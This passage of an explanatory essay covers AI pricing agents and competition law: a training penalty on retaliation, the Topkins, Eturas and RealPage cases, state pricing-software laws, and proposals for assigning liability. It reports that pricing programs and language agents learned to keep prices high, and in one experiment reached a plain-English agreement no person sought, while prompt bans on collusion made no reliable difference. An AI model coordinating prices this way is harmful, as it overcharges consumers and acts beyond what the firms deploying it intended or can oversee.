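Sivachandran and Paleja penalize retaliation instead of words. During training, their method compares how often a program chooses each price after a rival cuts its price and when the rival doesn't, and penalizes the difference. If a program charges a low price 90 percent of the time after a cut and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the two patterns differ by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the program loses 0.16 per round, more than the 0.12 that a seller in Lee's market gains from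 collusion.

They prove that with two sellers and a large enough penalty, collusion that depends on the threat of punishment cannot be a stable result of learning. In their experiments, the method substantially reduced collusion among Q-learning programs in price and quantity competition. It also worked with a deep-learning version in price competition.

The method could penalize honest sellers, which also tend to lower their prices when a rival does. This problem doesn't arise in the proof, because the competing sellers charge the same price every round. The method also fails to prevent high prices that don't depend on threats. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes two sellers that consider only the present and choose their pricing methods independently, yet repeatedly raise their prices to collusive levels. A firm that profits from collusion also has no reason to penalize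 its own program for colluding unless a law or a marketplace requires it to.

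## Competition law and pricing agents

Competition law could give firms a reason to stop their agents from keeping prices high, but it applies mainly to firms that have made an agreement. In most of the experiments with pricing programs and language agents, nobody agreed to anything, so the same conduct in a real market would probably be legal.

### Why high prices alone are legal

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement between separate parties. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns it without studying its effect on the market. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Customers can sue for three times their loss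 in either case, but in practice US prosecutors bring criminal charges under section 1 only for per se violations.

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices." In the dyestuffs case of 1972, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Suppose a manager tells a competitor at a trade fair that her prices will rise next month, and the competitor says nothing but raises his prices too. They have no agreement, but this is probably a concerted practice, because a firm that receives such information and stays in the market is presumed to use it. If he had only seen her new price on her website and matched it, he would have done nothing illegal, because EU law lets firms adapt to what their competitors visibly do.

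The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defense of the agreement requirement in 1962. He argued that a seller with few competitors can't avoid thinking about how they will react. If high prices were illegal without an agreement, he said, a court would have to order sellers to ignore what they know or set the prices itself. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high together are choosing to do so and could stop. Courts have mostly followed Turner, but his argument is weaker for software because a developer can withhold rivals' prices from a program or erase its memory, which no court could do to a manager.

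### Software that carries out a human cartel

The easiest cases are those where people agree on prices and use software to apply them. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, with fixing the prices of posters on Amazon. He and his competitors had agreed on prices, and he wrote code that made his company's pricing software follow the agreement. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine.

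The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes a similar case from 2016 in its blog post *AI and collusion* (2026). Two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set their software accordingly. The CMA calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal." Neither case settled how the law treats programs that coordinate by themselves, because people had made the agreement first.

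A manager who told a language agent to arrange prices with a competitor's agent would probably be in the same position as Topkins. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, the Justice Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, Daniel Glad, argued that intent lies in a person's decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. He also expects software to leave more evidence than a traditional cartel, because every automated bid and question to a language model can create a record.

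### One supplier for several competitors

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a common supplier. The supplier is the hub, and its contracts with the competitors are the spokes. The disputed part is usually the rim, an agreement among the competitors themselves. Without a rim, US courts judge the separate contracts with the supplier under the rule of reason.

In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice considered Lithuanian travel agencies that sold trips through a shared booking system. In 2009 the system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3 percent cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Court ruled that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut that presumption by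 showing, for example, that it had publicly objected, told the authorities or regularly given larger discounts.

The Court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, and left the Lithuanian courts to decide whether one had. That would be harder to decide for a firm whose messages go to an AI agent, because the ruling doesn't establish whether a firm knows what only its agent has read.

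In the US, *Gibson v. Cendyn* concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same company's pricing software. Guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. They also claimed that the separate licenses, taken together, had raised room prices. The trial court dismissed both claims. According to Mondaq, the guests dropped the first claim on appeal. Inside Class Actions (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected the second in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Law360.

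The appeals court reasoned that the licenses left each hotel free to set its own prices. It therefore decided that competitors don't break the law merely by licensing the same pricing software. It did not decide whether they break the law when they agree to follow the software, or when the supplier pools their confidential data. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) noted at the time that this was the only federal appellate ruling on the subject and that the lower courts disagreed.

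A Seattle court had ruled the other way in December 2024, when *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* allowed renters to pursue a per se claim over rent-setting software. Glad attributes the difference to the rim, meaning the agreement among competitors in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In his view, competitors form that agreement if they understand that their confidential data will help set one another's prices and take part on that basis. This is a prosecutor's reading, and courts may want stronger evidence of an agreement.

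One useful test for an agreement is whether a firm would have bought the software if no competitor had. Suppose a program earns a landlord an extra $20 per apartment by forecasting demand better, and $45 if neighboring landlords use it too. The landlord has a good reason to buy it either way, so the purchase is weak evidence of an agreement. If the program lost money unless the neighboring landlords also used it, buying it would be much stronger evidence that the landlord expected them to.

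### What the RealPage settlements changed

The Justice Department sued RealPage over its rent-setting software in August 2024. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the settlement in detail. It allows RealPage to keep selling the software but restricts how the company uses information that landlords don't make public:

- When the software calculates a rent, it generally can't use nonpublic data from buildings with other owners. A building with less than two years of its own data may borrow some from outside its metropolitan area if its owner has no comparable building.
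- RealPage can train its models on other owners' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. Even then, other owners' rents can train only the model that predicts whether tenants will renew after receiving an offer.
- If RealPage constructs an artificial demand curve for a building, it can't use the same curve for another owner's building in the same metropolitan area.
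- Landlords must be able to reject recommendations freely. RealPage can't reward them for accepting, and automatic acceptance requires limits that each user sets individually.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

The rule on demand curves covers a form of coordination that needs no exchange of data, since two similar buildings with the same assumed demand would tend to receive similar recommendations. But the settlement still allows the software to use public asking rents. Programs in the Q-learning experiments reached high prices with no more information about their rivals than that, so the settlement removes a shared source of confidential data but doesn't rule out learned coordination.

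A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). Several landlords have settled separately with the department. One of them, Willow Bridge, promises in the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) not to agree with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product.

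Greystar, a large property manager, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in the RealPage litigation, according to Courthouse News. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that the landlord LivCor settled with nine states for the same amount. States are still pursuing RealPage itself, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes their argument that the federal settlement doesn't end their case.

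In May 2026 a judge let New Jersey's own antitrust claims proceed against RealPage and most of the landlord defendants, because the state alleged that all but one had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). If other courts reason the same way, a firm that always accepts its software's price may be in a weaker legal position than one that sometimes overrides it.

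Renters have also won settlements worth 359.9 million dollars from 41 landlords and management companies, which a Tennessee court gave final approval on October 15, 2026. *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* (IBTimes UK) reports that about 222 million dollars will remain after legal fees and certain other costs, but before the cost of administering the fund. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the case as settled, but IBTimes UK reports that claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue. *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* (Beck, 2026) reports that a further settlement was under discussion in October.

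The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on whether they had colluded, so the large payment sets no precedent on what counts as an agreement made through software.

### Programs built to react predictably

A firm might choose a program that matches any price cut within minutes and advertise this to discourage competitors from cutting prices. If it does this alone, there is no agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to address such independent conduct in the *Ethyl* case, which concerned producers of a gasoline additive who had independently adopted practices that made prices easier to coordinate. An appeals court ruled against the Commission in 1984 because, without an agreement, it had to show something more, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of an independent business reason.

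That exception could matter for pricing programs. A seller can easily justify matching competitors' discounts to keep its customers, but it would have more trouble justifying a program that keeps prices unprofitably low for a week after a competitor's discount and then returns to the old high price. The seller's instructions to the developer might show why the program was designed that way.

In Europe, a firm that tells competitors how its pricing program will react could be treated as having had contact with them. A concerted practice is much harder to prove if the firm says nothing and rivals work out the program's rule from public prices. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can also open a market investigation and order remedies without showing that firms reached an understanding, tacit or explicit. This seems better suited to predictable programs than a cartel case, because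 the authority can change how a market works without first deciding that someone broke the law.

Predictable pricing programs can also spread the effects of another company's violation. In 2018 the European Commission fined four electronics manufacturers a total of over 111 million euros for restricting the prices that online retailers could charge. Many other retailers used software that followed competitors' prices, so keeping a few low-priced retailers from discounting also raised prices at retailers that had not necessarily agreed to anything.

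### Agents that learn high prices on their own

If separate agents learn to keep prices high by watching public prices, US law offers little basis for a price-fixing case. In the EU, Article 101 probably doesn't apply either, because the firms have had no contact except through the market. The same reasoning applies to most of the experiments in which Q-learning programs or language agents could observe only prices. Better proof that an agent follows a reward-punishment strategy would not necessarily change the result, because it would not show that the firms had agreed on prices or been in contact.

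Agents that negotiate with one another can make an agreement that no person wanted or knew about. This might have happened if the agents in Anthropic's market experiment, which reached an agreement in plain English, had worked for real shops. US contract law already allows electronic agents to form a contract that no human has reviewed. A court could similarly recognize such an agreement in a civil antitrust case, but sending someone to prison for an agreement they did not foresee would be much harder to justify.

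In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a firm's pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant under the firm's control, and says the firm can't escape liability on the ground that an algorithm set its prices. Firms are normally responsible for what employees do for them, even if management doesn't know about it.

The other model comes from *VM Remonts*, a 2016 case in which an outside contractor prepared bids for competing suppliers of food to Latvian schools and used one bid to calculate the others. The Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's conduct if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. An agent that a firm instructs and can switch off looks more like an employee, while a finished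 pricing service run by another company looks more like the contractor. Published experiments on language agents could make firms more likely to be held liable under the contractor model, because they make the risk easier to foresee.

In his speech, Glad asked what the agreement is, where intent lies and whether the per se rule applies when language models are involved. His main example has two competitors feeding confidential data into one model and following its recommendations. He thinks the usual hub-and-spoke analysis applies if each understands that its data will influence the other's prices. He points out that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so a general-purpose model could become a hub if competing users know this. That argument seems weak for ordinary use, because a company can know that a provider trains on conversations without expecting a competitor's costs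 to affect the next day's prices.

Glad said explicitly that he was not announcing a theory for future charges. Nothing in the speech suggests that prosecutors would pursue a firm merely because its agent had learned from public prices. The law firm A&O Shearman thinks the department's position creates uncertainty about using AI tools.

The CMA accepts that agents could in theory learn to coordinate without being instructed to, though it says current use of agentic AI may be modest. It advises firms to test how their systems respond to different wording and to consider adding explicit bans on collusion to prompts. The tests seem useful, since small changes in wording had large effects on prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. A ban in the prompt is a weaker safeguard because it made no reliable difference in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, although it would at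 least give a firm some evidence of its intentions.

Both authorities also pay people to report cartels. The CMA offers up to 250,000 pounds, and the Justice Department paid its first reward, 1 million dollars, in January 2026. Glad expects rewards to work well in cases involving pricing software because engineers, data scientists and sales staff may all know how a tool operates. But nobody can report coordination that an agent has learned without anyone noticing.

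### New laws on pricing software

Some US states have rules specifically for pricing algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data "to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price or commercial term." The definition covers every industry and isn't limited to confidential data.

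The prohibitions are narrower than the definition. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. Two shops could therefore use the same language model to analyze each other's public prices without breaking the new rules, as long as nobody agreed to this or coerced anyone. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's antitrust statute, because a complaint has to plausibly allege an agreement but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

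New York went further for housing. Its law took effect in December 2025 and was the first statewide ban of its kind, according to Multifamily Dive. It prohibits helping landlords agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing software for that purpose. Subsection 3 also treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents or other lease terms on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function." Proof that the landlord used such software therefore largely replaces proof of an agreement.

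RealPage challenged subsection 3 as a restriction on free speech. On September 29, 2026, a federal judge blocked the attorney general from enforcing it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated software recommendations as commercial speech, so the state had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal. The judge called the decision a "close call."

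The main problem was that the ban did not distinguish between public and confidential data. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) reports that, as the judge read the law, a landlord could break it by hiring a consultant who used software to analyze publicly listed rents. The order is preliminary, and the ban on helping landlords collude remains in force. *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 2026) reports that New York asked the judge to reconsider and that RealPage opposed the request in late October.

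New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect in July 2027, may be easier to defend because it is tied to competitors' nonpublic information and parallel pricing. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the law doesn't treat data as public if people have to pay for them. But its narrower scope would probably exclude agents that learn only from free public prices.

It is also unclear how far the New York ruling would extend to autonomous agents. A program that sets a price without first advising anyone may not be speaking. But a law that applied only to automatic pricing could be easy to avoid by having an employee click "accept" on every recommendation.

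### Three proposals and the case against them

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain pricing methods in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He argued that courts look for communication between managers because they can't observe the strategies in managers' heads, but that a program's strategy can be examined by reading its code or testing how it responds to different inputs. Researchers could run programs in simulated markets, compare those that collude with those that compete, and identify features found mainly in the colluding programs. Using a program with those features would be illegal, with or without an agreement.

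It is hard to define which pricing algorithms to ban. A rule against lowering prices after a rival's cut would ban ordinary competition. A rule against punishing cuts and then returning to high prices would be more accurate, but it might also cover a shop that matches temporary sales. It would also miss the high prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues derived without any threats. Language agents have no fixed pricing rule that a court could read. A general ban on algorithms that might produce collusion does not seem workable now, but a ban limited to programs with a deliberate punishment rule and no credible business purpose does.

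Another option is to test agents before firms use them. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) calls for companies to disclose pricing prompts and run simulations with different wording. In the paper's test, two Gemini agents chose how much of two goods to produce. Agents told to focus on efficiency divided the market after two rounds, while those told to dominate their competitor took five rounds to reach partial specialization. Each version ran for only ten rounds, and specialization can be efficient, so the test is weak evidence for a new legal duty, but it illustrates why a regulator might want to see the prompt as well as the code.

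Certification would have to cover combinations of agents. With 50 approved agents, a two-seller market has 1,275 possible pairings, counting each agent paired with a copy of itself, and there are far more cases to test once prompts and market conditions vary. An agent might also pass against the regulator's test opponents and learn to collude later, much as the trained programs of Calvano and colleagues did with new partners. Approval would need to expire whenever the firm changed the model or its instructions, and the expense of repeated certification could favor large suppliers over small ones. Test results are probably more useful as evidence that a firm took care than as grounds for a permanent license.

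The most direct proposal is to hold firms responsible for the prices their agents set, however the agents arrive at them. This would cover learned coordination and give firms an incentive to prevent it. But it revives Turner's objection, because a court would have to decide what the competitive price was. Firms might avoid price increases they could not easily explain, even when their costs had risen. With several sellers, the court would also have to decide which of them was responsible.

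### The seller that leads and the seller that profits

In an ordinary price-fixing case, this last question hardly matters to the victims. US law makes each member of a cartel liable for the whole loss, and a member that pays can't demand a contribution from the others. Without an agreement there is no cartel, so a rule based on outcomes has to assign liability to each seller separately.

Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, in which Gemini led and DeepSeek earned more, show how much depends on the measure. Applying Lee's demand formula to their average prices gives the following amounts per round, with prices and profits in the same units as before:

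| Possible basis for liability | Each Gemini seller | Each DeepSeek seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price above the competitive level | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Overcharge paid by its customers | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Profit above the competitive level | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Extra profit available from the best one-round price cut | 0.082 | 0.060 |

The Gemini sellers look more responsible by the first and last measures, and the DeepSeek sellers by the other two. Making only the leaders pay could still bring prices down. If the two Gemini sellers had to cover the entire overcharge, each would owe about 0.217, more than the 0.167 it earned, and would do better to compete. The DeepSeek sellers would then lose the high prices they had profited from. EU law already does something similar for proven cartels. Since the *Kone* judgment of 2014, cartel members can be liable for the higher prices of outsiders who merely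 followed the market.

But a court would first have to identify the leader. From outside, the leader looks much like a seller that raises its price because its own costs have gone up, which is legal without an agreement. Targeting the followers has a worse side effect. They were the cheaper sellers, so a fine based on their extra profit could punish a shop for winning customers with a lower price.

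The last row suggests a fairer basis for liability. Both kinds of seller passed up a profitable price cut, and each firm could have discovered this from its own costs and sales if it had enough data on demand. An outside auditor calculating regret often has to guess those costs, but the firm knows them. Legislators could require firms that use autonomous pricing agents to keep records and run this check, and make them liable for knowingly keeping an agent that repeatedly gives up profit to preserve high prices. This rule would not cover every supracompetitive price, and it would need an exception for firms with an ordinary reason not to cut prices, such as limited stock. But it would apply to both leaders and followers, and firms could detect and correct the conduct that made them liable.
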